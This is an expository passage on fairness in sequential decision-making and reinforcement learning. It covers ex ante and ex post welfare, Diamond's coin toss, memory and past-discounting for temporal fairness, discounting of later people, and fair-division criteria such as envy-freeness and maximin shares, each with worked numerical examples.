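Lotteries L and M show why the result holds. Under either one, each patient has an even chance of gaining 1, so by the third premise the two are equally good overall. By the first premise, the overall score of a lottery is the average of the scores of its outcomes, so

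$$\tfrac12 W(1,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,1) = \tfrac12 W(1,1) + \tfrac12 W(0,0)$$

If W(0, 0) is 0, then W(1, 1) must equal W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so helping both patients is worth exactly as much as helping the first plus helping the second. Maximin violates this equality because it scores W(1, 1) as 1 and both W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) as 0. An egalitarian therefore has to give up one of the two premises. Ex ante rules give up expected utility for the overall ranking, while ex post rules give up the Pareto principle, which is why ex post maximin can prefer S to L when both patients prefer L.

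The second premise affects what the sum means. Suppose a patient thinks 25 healthy days for certain are as good as an even chance of 100 or none. On the patient's utility scale, 25 days must then count half as much as 100, as they do under a square root. Adding up such utilities favours people with few healthy days, because an extra day counts for more when a person has fewer. If the number of days is the true measure of well-being, the theorem has produced a version of the priority view. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised this type of objection. Greaves replies that the word "well-being" probably had no exact numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. The designer of a learning system faces the same issue. A certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same value, so rewards need a scale on which the two are equally good for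 the person.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the theorem also fails if people assign different probabilities to the same events. Suppose a gamble gives 1 to one of two neighbourhoods and 0 to the other, depending on whether the winter is mild. Each neighbourhood is 90 per cent sure that it will receive the 1, so each expects 0.9 and prefers the gamble to a certain 0.6 for each. Yet the gamble always yields a total of 1, while the certain option yields 1.2. Even a utilitarian then has to choose between ex ante and ex post evaluation. A Markov decision process has a single transition function, so this conflict arises only if the designer also considers the beneficiaries' own beliefs.

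### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against using expected utility for the overall ranking. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example, in which a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical citizens. If the citizens matter equally, giving the good to the first is just as good as giving it to the second. The independence axiom of expected utility then implies that tossing a coin to decide is just as good as giving it to the first citizen for certain. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second citizen a "fair shake".

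*State Dominance* supports Harsanyi's side. It requires an option to be at least as good overall if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. *Fairness and risk attitudes* explains that Diamond's judgement violates this condition. If the coin lands heads, H and L have the same result. If it lands tails, L benefits the second patient instead of the first, which is equally good, so the advantage of tossing the coin does not appear in either result.

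Epstein and Segal drop independence and keep only a weaker symmetry condition: if two options are equally good overall, a one-third chance of one and a two-thirds chance of the other must be as good as the reverse. They then add a condition that contradicts independence: if some people prefer one of those options and some prefer the other, an even chance of each must be strictly better than either. They prove that, together with the Pareto principle, expected utility for individuals and a continuity condition, these require welfare to be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is

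$$W = V_1 + V_2 + V_1 V_2$$

It gives H a score of 1 and L a score of 1.25. A toss weighted one-third to two-thirds scores 1.22 whichever patient it favours.

A strict preference for tossing a coin can justify giving up part of the benefit. Under the quadratic rule, a coin toss for 83 per cent of a dose is as good as giving one patient a whole dose. Ex ante maximin ranks a toss for even a hundredth of a dose above giving one patient a whole dose. The quadratic rule also scores (3, 0) and (1, 1) equally, at 3, but scores an even chance of the two at 3.5. It therefore ranks the gamble above an equal division, even though the gamble may leave the second person with nothing. Harsanyi argued in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but still defend the preference for randomising.

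### Why a lottery can be fair

The philosopher John Broome offers an explanation of what makes the toss in Diamond's example fair. It is based on *claims*, which are reasons, owed to a person, for that person to have a good. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one dose, they cannot both have it, but an equal chance partly makes up for this by giving each a kind of substitute satisfaction. Some unfairness remains because one patient still goes without the dose, but less than if the clinic had picked the first patient outright.

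Broome's notion of fairness is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that if candidates with equal claims all get the same amount, "fairness has been perfectly achieved", even if they get nothing. Lottery M is then perfectly fair even when the batch fails, and so is the split dose. This doesn't mean the clinic should choose either of them over L, because the reasons for satisfying claims at all are separate from fairness.

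If one patient's claim is twice as strong as the other's, the fair choice on Broome's account is a weighted lottery with chances of two thirds and one third. Ex ante maximin would keep the chances even, as long as the dose is worth 1 to each patient. Ex ante Nash welfare can produce the weighted lottery if the designer gives the value for the patient with the stronger claim an exponent of 2. But the designer still has to find the right weight, which critics of weighted lotteries think is almost impossible to calculate.

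One can also value the toss while keeping all of Harsanyi's premises. If being passed over without a chance harms the second patient, the result of H is something like (1, −0.3), while L still gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). The total is then 0.7 under H and 1 under L, so L is better. A sceptic will object that describing outcomes in enough detail can reconcile the axioms with any counterexample, so anyone who defends the toss this way needs independent grounds for thinking that the harm is real.

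Rewarding a fair procedure is also technically difficult in reinforcement learning. A reward Rᵢ(s, a) depends on the action the system takes, not on the probability of choosing it. When the first patient gets the dose, the reward is the same whether the policy used an internal coin toss or always favours that patient. To reward a fair procedure, the designer would have to make the coin toss a separate action and record in the state that it took place.

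### Tossing again

Suppose the clinic tosses the coin and the first patient wins. The clinic can now hand over the dose, which gives the result (1, 0), or toss again, which gives the expected profile (0.5, 0.5). An ex ante rule that preferred L to H now prefers a second toss for the same reason. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Her son loses and asks for another toss, but she refuses because he has had his chance.

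A scheduler that considers only what happens from the present onward could not give the mother's answer. If each new toss takes a day and γ = 0.9, then after the first toss it compares giving the winner the dose, worth (1, 0), with tossing again, worth (0.45, 0.45). Under ex ante maximin, it tosses again that day and every day after, so neither patient ever gets the dose. A rule that satisfies expected utility avoids this because it assigns no gain to tossing again.

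The mother is consistent because she judges her whole plan from before the first toss, and from that point a second toss would only waste time. A system can do the same by always evaluating its policy from a fixed starting state. But the right action then depends on a past that may no longer matter. Cousins and colleagues' example of the head start has the same difficulty. It is also unclear how far back to go. Someone could defend H by saying that chance had already decided which patient would come first on the clinic's list, and could describe almost any inequality as the result of an earlier lottery.

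### The case for judging results

"Decide as you would with full information", a paper by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that Greaves cites, argues against the ex ante Pareto principle. In the clinic example, the choice is between the coin toss L and the split dose S. Anyone who knew how the coin would land would be choosing between (0.4, 0.4) and either (1, 0) or (0, 1). An egalitarian who would choose the even split in both cases therefore knows before the toss that they would choose it with full information. Not knowing which patient would win seems a poor reason to choose the coin toss instead.

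The patients might object that they both prefer L, and that the clinic would be overruling them to secure an equality neither has asked for. This objection seems strong when S gives each patient much less than L does on average, and weaker when the difference is small. Under ex post maximin, the clinic would choose S even if S gave each patient only 0.01.

Ex post views also differ on whether it matters that people share the same fate. Alpha fairness with α = 0.5, which in effect adds up square roots, scores both L and M at 1 and S at 1.26 when applied ex post. It ranks the safe option higher for each patient, but gives no weight to whether patients win or lose together. Ranking M above L therefore requires a welfare function that compares people, such as maximin or generalized Gini welfare. Parfit's distinction between priority and equality can thus change which option is chosen under risk.

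In many applications, the dispute matters less when decisions are repeated. If the clinic tosses a coin to allocate each of 100 doses between two patients, each can expect 50, and the one who does worse gets about 46 on average. With a single dose, each can expect 0.5, and the one who does worse gets 0. An ex ante objective is therefore fairly safe when the same people face many small, independent lotteries, but much riskier for one-time decisions such as transplants. It can also hide much of the variation in individual results when each beneficiary is a large group, because the group's average may hardly vary.

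Mongin and Pivato also review compromises between the two approaches. A simple one averages the ex ante and ex post scores. With maximin, this gives 0 for H, 0.25 for L, 0.4 for S and 0.5 for M. The coin toss (L) now ranks above handing over the dose (H), as Diamond wanted, and still ranks below sharing the same fate (M). But the compromise violates both disputed premises, because it distinguishes H from L and ranks S above L, although both patients prefer L.

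### Two return criteria

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the ex ante objective *scalarised expected return* and the ex post objective *expected scalarised return*. Scalarising turns a list of numbers into one number. The ex ante objective takes the expectation before scalarising, and the ex post objective takes it afterwards. The names are easy to confuse, and papers disagree about which objective some earlier work used.

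In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) describe their problem as maximising expected welfare, which is the expected scalarised return criterion. Their main example of a welfare function is Nash welfare. They point out that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never higher than the function of the average. They compare an even lottery over (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a guaranteed profile slightly below (0.5, 0.5). The lottery's expected Nash welfare is 0, so the guaranteed profile scores higher on their objective, even though both people expect slightly more from the lottery. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* wrongly attributes the other criterion, scalarised expected return, to them.

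Siddique and colleagues correctly describe Fan and colleagues' objective but object that it "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear. They recommend maximising the welfare of expected returns instead. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but does not show that either is fairer. The recommended objective gives lottery L a maximin score of 0.5 even though one patient is certain to get nothing, so it cannot ensure fair results. Siddique and colleagues have a point if fairness concerns chances, because expected maximin and expected Nash welfare both fail to rank L above H. Their objection therefore depends on an ex ante view of fairness, which needs a separate argument.

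Their own method in fact maximises expected welfare. It rewards each step by the increase in the welfare of the totals so far:

$$\tilde r_t = W(R_t + r_t) - W(R_t)$$

Here R_t lists the rewards accumulated before step t, and r_t lists the new ones. Summing over the steps leaves only the final welfare minus the initial welfare. Suppose a clinic serves one neighbourhood on the first day and another on the second. With maximin, the learner gets a reward of 0 and then 1, so it learns to alternate. But the average of these sums over many runs is expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues prove this equality and then treat expected welfare as the welfare of expected returns.

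They evaluate the trained policies differently, by averaging the returns first and then applying the Gini formula. By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare is a lower bound on that score, so a method that raises expected welfare may well raise the score too. But the bound can be very loose. For L with maximin, expected welfare is 0 and the score is 0.5.

### Which objective needs memory

From a fixed start, the ex ante objective depends only on the occupancy measure, because each beneficiary's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. For any policy, however much of the past it remembers, there is a stationary policy that chooses actions in the same proportions in each state. This stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same values and ex ante welfare. Memory therefore cannot improve on the best stationary policy,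 as long as that policy may randomise. Memory can help if stationary policies must be deterministic, as in the problem with two arms that each reward a different person, where alternating beat always pulling the same arm.

The occupancy measure does not determine how returns vary from one run to the next. The same two arms, with γ = 0.9, show how much this matters to the ex post objective:

| Policy | Returns in one run | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
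|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once, then keep to that arm | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Toss again at every step | Varying, with a total of 10 | 5 | About 4.1 |
| Alternate | (5.26, 4.74) | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| First person gets pulls 1–6 and 12, second gets the rest | (4.9994, 5.0006) | 4.9994 | 4.9994 |

The first two policies have the same occupancy measure, yet one makes a single draw decide everything and the other spreads the luck over time. The fair coin is optimal ex ante but loses ex post to both policies that follow a fixed sequence. Those policies need to remember their place in the sequence. (Whether it is fair to make someone wait through six turns is a question about timing, which neither score addresses.)

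Siddique and colleagues conclude that a fair policy must depend on past rewards. They reason that if the last decision adds 1 to one of two people's totals, it should help whoever is behind, whether the totals so far are 10 and 2 or 2 and 10. Suppose both histories are equally likely and the Gini weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Expected welfare is 5.33 if the policy helps whoever is behind and 5.17 if it tosses a coin. But each person's expected total is 6.5 under either policy, so ex ante welfare is 6.5 in both cases. The example therefore supports using past rewards only if the objective is expected welfare, which Siddique and colleagues reject.

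Keeping track of past rewards makes the ex post problem much larger. If three neighbourhoods can each earn 0 or 1 a day for 30 days, without discounting, there are up to 29,791 combinations of totals, and the scheduler may need a different action for each of them in every state of the clinic. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, even in problems with few enough states to list in a table. They therefore adapt a standard learning algorithm to take past rewards into account when choosing an action, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be the best.

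## Fairness over time

Two policies can give everyone the same total in every run and still differ in who has to wait for it. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Creager and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with the distribution of vaccines to different countries. Sending large batches to one country after another may make logistical sense, but it may be unfair to the countries served last, even if they eventually get their full share.

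Suppose 20,000 doses arrive each month for two countries, A and B, with equal populations and equal needs. The table shows four ways to divide four months' supply between them. Each dose counts as a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9 per month.

| Who gets each month's doses | Gap between totals after each month | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20,000; 40,000; 20,000; 0 | 38,000 | 30,780 |
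| A, B, A, B | 20,000; 0; 20,000; 0 | 36,200 | 32,580 |
| A, B, B, A | 20,000; 0; 20,000; 0 | 34,580 | 34,200 |
| Half to each | 0; 0; 0; 0 | 34,390 | 34,390 |

Every plan gives each country 40,000 doses, so the plans are equivalent without discounting. With discounting, the first plan is worth 23 per cent more to A than to B. The third plan almost removes this difference without splitting any shipments.

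### When to check

Alamdari and colleagues score the whole history up to step t with a number F, where 1 means perfectly fair. For the vaccines, F could be 1 minus the gap as a share of all doses delivered so far. Their standards differ in when F has to be high:

- *Long-term fairness* requires F to approach 1 eventually.
- *Anytime fairness* requires F to be at least 1 − ε at every step of a stated interval.
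- *Periodic fairness* with period k requires F to reach 1 at least once in any k consecutive steps.
- *Bounded fairness* judges a limited stretch of the process, which might end after a year or after every million doses.

Splitting each shipment passes all of these. If the countries repeat the other three plans indefinitely, all three are fair in the long term. A, B, A, B and A, B, B, A are also periodically fair with a period of two months, but A, A, B, B only with a period of four. Under A, A, B, B, the gap never exceeds 40,000 doses while the total keeps growing, so after month 38 the gap is always below 5 per cent of the doses that have arrived. Yet B still waits two months in the fourth year, as it did in the first. The same wait has less effect on a score based on running totals as time passes. Cimpean and colleagues calculate fairness over a history that can start and end at any time,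 so a designer could check only the latest two months.

Totals also don't show who is usually ahead. Under A, B, A, B, country B ties with country A every second month but never leads. Alamdari and colleagues suggest measuring the share of time that each party spends in first place, counting ties, and taking the lowest share. This gives 1/4 for A, A, B, B, 1/2 for A, B, A, B and 3/4 for A, B, B, A. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead assesses whether everyone gets the resource often enough and regularly enough, with perfect alternation as its baseline. By that standard, A, B, A, B is better than A, B, B, A. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) also argues that comparing totals can mislead when order matters, and finds that agents learning independently have trouble coordinating their turns.

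### Remembering who got what

Standard learning algorithms need a reward that depends only on the current state and action. This kind of fairness doesn't fit, because whether the next shipment should go to B depends on who got the earlier ones. Alamdari and colleagues prove that redefining the states does not solve the problem in general. In their example, a shop gives one doughnut at a time to one of two customers, and unfairness is the difference between their totals. That difference can reach any whole number if the shop stays open long enough, but a function of the current state, action and next state can take only finitely many values if there are finitely many states and actions.

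Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state, as Siddique and colleagues do with past rewards, and a fixed rule updates it after every step. If the memory holds each person's total reward so far, the welfare of those totals can serve as an ordinary reward. Alamdari and colleagues sum the welfare scores from every step, so their objective favours policies that are fair throughout, whereas an ex post objective scores only the final result. Checking fairness periodically requires adding only a counter that shows when the next check is due.

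A finite memory is enough only if the quantity it tracks takes finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute the current value from the history. Running totals meet these conditions only if the process ends, for example if the shop closes after 100 doughnuts, and even then the number of possible combinations of totals is very large.

*FairQCM*, their learning algorithm, handles this by reusing experience. Suppose three customers have had 3, 2 and 0 doughnuts, and the server gives one to the third, making the totals 3, 2 and 1. Past totals don't affect who comes to the counter, so the algorithm can calculate that the same action would have turned 4, 4 and 1 into 4, 4 and 2. It trains on both the real step and the hypothetical ones.

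The main experiment had five customers, each at the counter with probability 0.8, and one doughnut to give out per step for 100 steps. A doughnut given to an absent customer was wasted and earned no reward. Otherwise the reward was the logarithm of the Nash welfare of the customers' doughnut totals, with 1 added to each total to keep the product above zero. Each real step supplied up to 32 imagined ones. In ten runs of 1,000 episodes, FairQCM achieved higher accumulated Nash welfare than four other learners. The first stored the same totals, the second stored each customer's lead over the lowest total, the third reset the totals whenever they were equal, and the fourth was a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. A smaller test with three customers and 12 steps, using a table instead of a neural network, gave a similar result.

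The second experiment simulated a bank with four applicants in two groups. Members of one group began with a 0.5 probability of repaying a loan and members of the other with 0.9. Repayment raised an applicant's probability by 0.1 and default lowered it by the same amount. Over 40 steps, the bank lost reward in proportion to the gap between the numbers of loans the two groups had received, and it faced a large penalty if its profit margin fell short of 10 per cent. Every learner met the profit target, and FairQCM had the best fairness score. (That score counts loans and ignores their later effects on the borrowers.)

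In each experiment, FairQCM used the same memory as one of the methods it was compared with, so its lead did not come from a difference in memory. Some of the lead may have come from larger training batches. In the doughnut shop experiment, FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the plain learners and 256 for the recurrent network.

### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory in which old rewards gradually lose weight:

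$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t$$

Here uᵢᵗ is the reward person i receives at step t, and γ_p is a *past-discount factor* between 0 and 1. At γ_p = 1 rewards from all steps count equally, and at 0 only the current reward counts. If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, the discounted total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ_p), which is 100 for γ_p = 0.99, whereas an undiscounted total could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. The weight of a past reward halves about every 7 steps at γ_p = 0.9 and every 69 steps at 0.99.

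They tested the idea on ten people who shared two indivisible resources per step. Each resource was worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to eight of them, and between 0.8 and 1 to the two who were advantaged. The reward gave 90 per cent of the weight to improvements in welfare, calculated from the remembered amounts, and the rest to the total benefit handed out. They trained each system for a million steps, ten times per setting, and measured inequality on people's undiscounted totals.

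With perfect recall, the system did well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a system without memory, which kept serving the two advantaged people. Systems with fading memories learned fair policies at every length. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but maximin needed 0.99. Kumar and Yeoh attribute this difference to maximin's sparser signal, since the minimum changes only when something happens to the worst-off person.

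Gradual forgetting therefore made the final totals more equal, even when equality was measured without forgetting. This is good evidence that forgetting helps training. It is weaker evidence that long-run fairness requires forgetting, because a million training steps cover 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh observe that some of the weaker systems seemed to be catching up when training stopped. Tracking each person's lead over the person with the lowest total might also help, since these leads stay small as long as the policy is fair.

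### Whole lives or single moments

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human lives. Most egalitarians, including Rawls and Thomas Nagel, compare lives as a whole. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, reviews the usual reasons. Someone who has less today may have chosen to work less, which we can see only by looking at a longer period. Each person also remains the same person throughout life, and any shorter period seems arbitrary.

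In 1989 the philosopher Dennis McKerlie challenged this view with a case of people who change places. In the version that Cass discusses, one caste dominates another for twenty years, then they swap roles, and they keep swapping. Over their lives, members of both castes spend equal time as masters and subordinates, yet few people would call the society equal.

Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, compare three views using lives with four stages:

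| Case | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Changing places | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 |
| Fixed places | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The second case is equal under *whole-life equality* but unequal under *momentary equality*, which compares people living at the same time. Simply adding up the momentary inequality at each stage, however, makes the second case exactly as unequal as the third, in which one person has nothing for life. Galanis and Veneziani also imagine a nuclear plant that will eventually explode and leave later generations with nothing. Momentary equality gives no reason to object to this as long as people alive at the same time always have equal welfare.

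Galanis and Veneziani favour a third view, which compares *corresponding stages* of people's lives, such as one person's childhood with another's. On this view, changing places is objectionable, but a society where everyone has a happy youth and a miserable old age is acceptable. They think any objection to such a society must come from a value other than equality.

Cass argues that some goods have to be available at every moment, whatever a person has had before. If we could measure autonomy from 0 to 5, a life with 5 in the first half and 0 in the second would have the same total as one with 2 and then 3, but the person would spend half of it without the basic conditions for living autonomously. Likewise, extra influence in youth does not compensate old people for losing their freedom of speech. A learning system that affects such goods would need a minimum level of them at every step,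 because the total could be high even if someone went without them for a period.

Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, argues that if cases of changing places trouble us, we should explain our concern by the priority view and not by equality. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, also finds that priority is easier to defend than equality when applied to people at particular times. But a purely momentary form of priority shares a weakness with momentary equality, because neither distinguishes changing places from fixed places. If we add up the square roots of all eight numbers in each case, the steady case scores 17.9 and the other two both score 12.6. If we instead add up the square roots of each person's lifetime total, the steady and changing cases tie at 8.9 and the fixed case scores 6.3. Someone who thinks changing places is worse than the steady case but better than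 fixed places would have to combine the two methods.

The names of the technical definitions don't always show which of these views they match. Long-term fairness is the whole-life view applied to a run instead of a life. Anytime fairness compares totals since the start, so it measures whether lives have been equal so far, although its name suggests the momentary view. Under a purely momentary view, every month in which a whole shipment goes to one country is unfair, even when that country is catching up. Kumar and Yeoh's system without memory fits that view, and fading memory lies between it and the whole-life view. None of these definitions compares corresponding stages, which would require measuring time separately for each person from when that person arrives.

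### Can forgetting be fair?

Kumar and Yeoh motivate past-discounting partly with psychological findings that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. These findings may explain why a system that discounts the past would seem acceptable, but they don't show that it is fair. Victims and beneficiaries may also forget at different speeds.

Kappel considers a possible moral reason for discounting the past. If a person's psychological ties to the past weaken with time, old benefits and burdens may count for less in deciding what that person should get now. We would then compare people's discounted sums of well-being, as seen from the present. The memory formula does this for the past, but nothing links its half-life of seven allocations to how quickly anyone's ties weaken.

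Kumar and Yeoh also give an example in which perfect recall seems unfair. Alice is alone for ten steps and receives a benefit worth 1 at each, then Bob joins. If the system always serves whoever has the lower remembered total, perfect recall gives Bob the next ten benefits in a row. With γ_p = 0.9, he gets five in a row before they start taking turns, and Alice stays about five ahead permanently. This compromise may seem reasonable when Alice took nothing from Bob during the first ten steps, but the formula would produce the same result if Bob had been there all along and the system had ignored him. A designer who thinks Alice's early benefits should not count against her could start both totals at zero when Bob arrives and use perfect recall from then on.

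Gradually forgetting past treatment also creates an incentive to delay making up for neglect. If a clinic has neglected a neighbourhood for a year, it owes the neighbourhood less with every further month in which it merely treats everyone equally. That seems hard to justify if the neglect was the clinic's fault.

Past- and future-discounting can lead to opposite conclusions about the same plan. Looking ahead with γ = 0.9, the order A, A, B, B is worth 38,000 to A and 30,780 to B. Looking back after the fourth month with γ_p = 0.9, the remembered amounts are 30,780 for A and 38,000 for B. The plan seems biased towards A beforehand and towards B afterwards, although each country received 40,000 doses.

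### Discounting people who come later

Engineers often choose the discount factor γ for technical reasons, such as keeping an endless sum finite, but it can also express several different claims. A later dose may prevent fewer infections because people fall ill while they wait. The programme may end early, in which case γ can stand for the chance that it continues for another month. Both are factual claims, and a designer can build them into the rewards and transition probabilities. *Pure time preference* is the further claim that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. With γ = 0.9 per day, a benefit 30 days away has about 4 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today.

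People may have good reason to be impatient about their own lives, but when later benefits go to different people, pure time preference gives those people less weight. Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of optimal saving in 1928, called this "ethically indefensible". Economists still disagree about it, most visibly over climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the risk of human extinction. William Nordhaus preferred about 1.5 per cent, so that his model would match the returns people demand on their investments. A benefit a century from now keeps 90 per cent of its weight at Stern's rate and 23 per cent at Nordhaus's. Stern's critics replied that a planner shouldn't override people's preferences, but people not yet born don't take part in today's markets.

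The effect of discounting also depends on the welfare function. Under the utilitarian sum, a person served 100 months later has almost no weight when γ = 0.9. Maximin over discounted values does the opposite and favours people served later. It would give B 23 per cent more doses than A to make up for B's two-month wait under A, A, B, B, and more than 37,000 times as many to make up for a wait of 100 months. Discounting each person's rewards from that person's own arrival avoids both results. Galanis and Veneziani take a similar approach in an economic model where people may discount their own old age, but maximin compares the lifetime welfare of different generations without discounting between them.

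Removing the discount is harder if the future has no end. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a ranking of endless consumption paths must involve some impatience if it satisfies a few conditions that seem reasonable. One is that small changes never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Another is that if two paths begin the same way, dropping the shared beginning and moving the rest earlier does not change their order.

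Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that equal treatment of generations conflicts with the Pareto principle if the ranking has no sudden jumps. An endless line of generations could have welfare levels that include every fraction from 0 to 1.

1. Raising the generation at 0 to 1 is a Pareto improvement, so the result must be strictly better than the original.
2. Now reshuffle the original levels instead. The generation at 0 moves to 1, the one at 0.01 drops to 0, the one at 0.02 drops to 0.01, and so on up to the one at 1, which drops to 0.99. If generations count equally, this is exactly as good as the original.
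3. The two results differ by at most 0.01 for any generation, and finer steps make the difference as small as we like. Without sudden jumps, the improvement can't be strictly better than the original, which contradicts step 1.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula that gives every infinite path a number, even a discontinuous one, can satisfy both the Pareto principle and equal treatment. Dropping the continuity requirement therefore does not help a designer who needs a numerical objective.

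Reinforcement learning has two standard objectives for problems that never end, and each violates one of these principles. The discounted sum satisfies the Pareto principle but gives less weight to people who come later. The long-run average reward weights all times equally, but it violates the Pareto principle because it ignores anything that happens in a finite period. For example, a clinic could neglect everyone for ten years and still get a perfect average if its service was perfect from then on.

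The conflict disappears when the process has an end. A scheduler that will run for five years can use γ = 1, and the undiscounted sum satisfies both principles. If learning works better with a discount, the designer can train with one and then compare the resulting policies by their undiscounted totals, as Kumar and Yeoh did with their forgetful systems.

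## Fair shares and freedom from envy

Most welfare functions need a common scale for different people's rewards. Economists who study *fair division* avoid this by letting each person judge the shares by their own preferences. In 1948, the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus proposed *proportionality*, which requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. *Envy-freeness* requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, traces this criterion, the first equity criterion for concrete allocation problems to use only people's rankings, to a 1967 work by Duncan Foley. Identical shares are always envy-free, but they often leave people with things they would gladly trade. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, therefore called a division fair only if it is both envy-free and Pareto-efficient.

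### A morning and an evening slot

Suppose two users share a machine that is free every morning and every evening. User 1 values the mornings at 8 and the evenings at 2, and user 2 values them at 6 and 4. User 1 gets a fraction x of the mornings, and user 2 gets the other mornings and all the evenings. User 1 then values their own share at 8x, and user 2 values theirs at 10 − 6x.

User 1 would value user 2's share at 10 − 8x, so user 1 feels no envy if x is at least 5/8. User 2 would value user 1's share at 6x, so user 2 feels no envy if x is at most 5/6.

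| Rule | x | Value to user 1 | Value to user 2 | Who is envious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 8 | 4 | User 2 |
| Maximin | 5/7 | 5.71 | 5.71 | Nobody |
| Nash welfare | 5/6 | 6.67 | 5 | Nobody |

If user 2 reported 12 and 8 instead of 6 and 4, the envy-free range and the Nash division would stay the same, but the maximin division would move to x = 1, which would make user 2 envious.

With two people, proportionality and envy-freeness allow the same divisions, because someone values their own share at at least half the total exactly when they value the other share no more than their own. With three people, envy-freeness is stricter. For example, someone who values the three shares at 4, 6 and 0 and receives the first has more than a third of the total value but still envies whoever receives the second.

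### Goods that nobody can split

If there is only one morning and one evening to give out, every division causes envy, since both users prefer the morning. *Envy-freeness up to one good* allows envy that would disappear if we removed some single good from the other person's bundle. People can achieve this by taking turns to pick, provided that a bundle's value is the sum of its goods' values. A stricter version, *EFX*, requires the envy to disappear whichever good we remove. Whether such a division always exists was a central open problem. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) settled it with a counterexample that has three people and eight goods, some of which partly duplicate each other. When values do add up, an EFX division always exists for three people, but the question is still open for four or more.

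The *maximin share* gives each person a guarantee instead. Imagine that you divide the goods into n bundles and then receive the one you like least. Your maximin share is the most you could secure in this way:

$$\text{MMS}_i = \max_{(P_1, \dots, P_n)} \ \min_j \ v_i(P_j)$$

A person's maximin share depends only on that person's own values, so unlike the maximin welfare function, it doesn't compare people. With one morning and one evening, the maximin share is 2 for user 1 and 4 for user 2. The guarantee is weak, because it is met even if user 1 gets only the evening, which is worth a fifth of the total by user 1's own values.

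With three or more people, it may be impossible to give everyone their maximin share. If each person values a bundle at the sum of its items' values, there is always a division that gives everyone at least 7/9 of their maximin share. In November 2026, Feige and Grinberg proved in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* that, for any fraction below 1, every sufficiently large group has a division that gives each member at least that fraction of their maximin share.

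Repetition also helps, because over six days user 1 can have five mornings and user 2 can have the other morning and all six evenings, which is exactly the Nash division.

### Why Nash welfare prevents envy

In the slot example, Nash welfare picks the last division before user 2 becomes envious. It can never go past that point if goods are divisible and values add up. Write Vᵢ for the value of person i's own bundle and vᵢ(g) for the value that i places on a good g. Moving a sliver of g from j to i raises the logarithm of the Nash product at the rate vᵢ(g)/Vᵢ and lowers it at the rate vⱼ(g)/Vⱼ. At the Nash optimum no such move can help, so for every good g that j holds,

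$$\frac{v_i(g)}{V_i} \le \frac{v_j(g)}{V_j}$$

When we sum this inequality over everything j holds, the right-hand side becomes Vⱼ/Vⱼ = 1, so i values j's whole bundle at no more than Vᵢ.

The ratios on the right also work as prices. In the example, mornings cost 1.2, evenings cost 0.8, and each user has a budget of 1. User 1 spends the whole budget on five sixths of the mornings. User 2 buys all the evenings and spends the remaining 0.2 on the last sixth of the mornings. Neither user envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's bundle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* treats a market with equal budgets as the central example of a division that is both efficient and envy-free.

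Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, argue for equal budgets over an egalitarian rule. One of their conditions is that people should not be able to affect the division by changing their bids on goods they don't receive either way. If user 1 lowers their bid for evenings from 2 to 1, the Nash division still gives them 5/6 of the mornings. But if the designer rescales each user's values to a total of 10 and then applies maximin, the same change reduces user 1's share of the mornings from 71 to 67 per cent.

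### Envy under a shared policy

The proof assumes that whatever one person gives up, another can receive. Some decision processes nearly satisfy this assumption. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) models problems such as ridesharing, where each person receives separate resources at every step.

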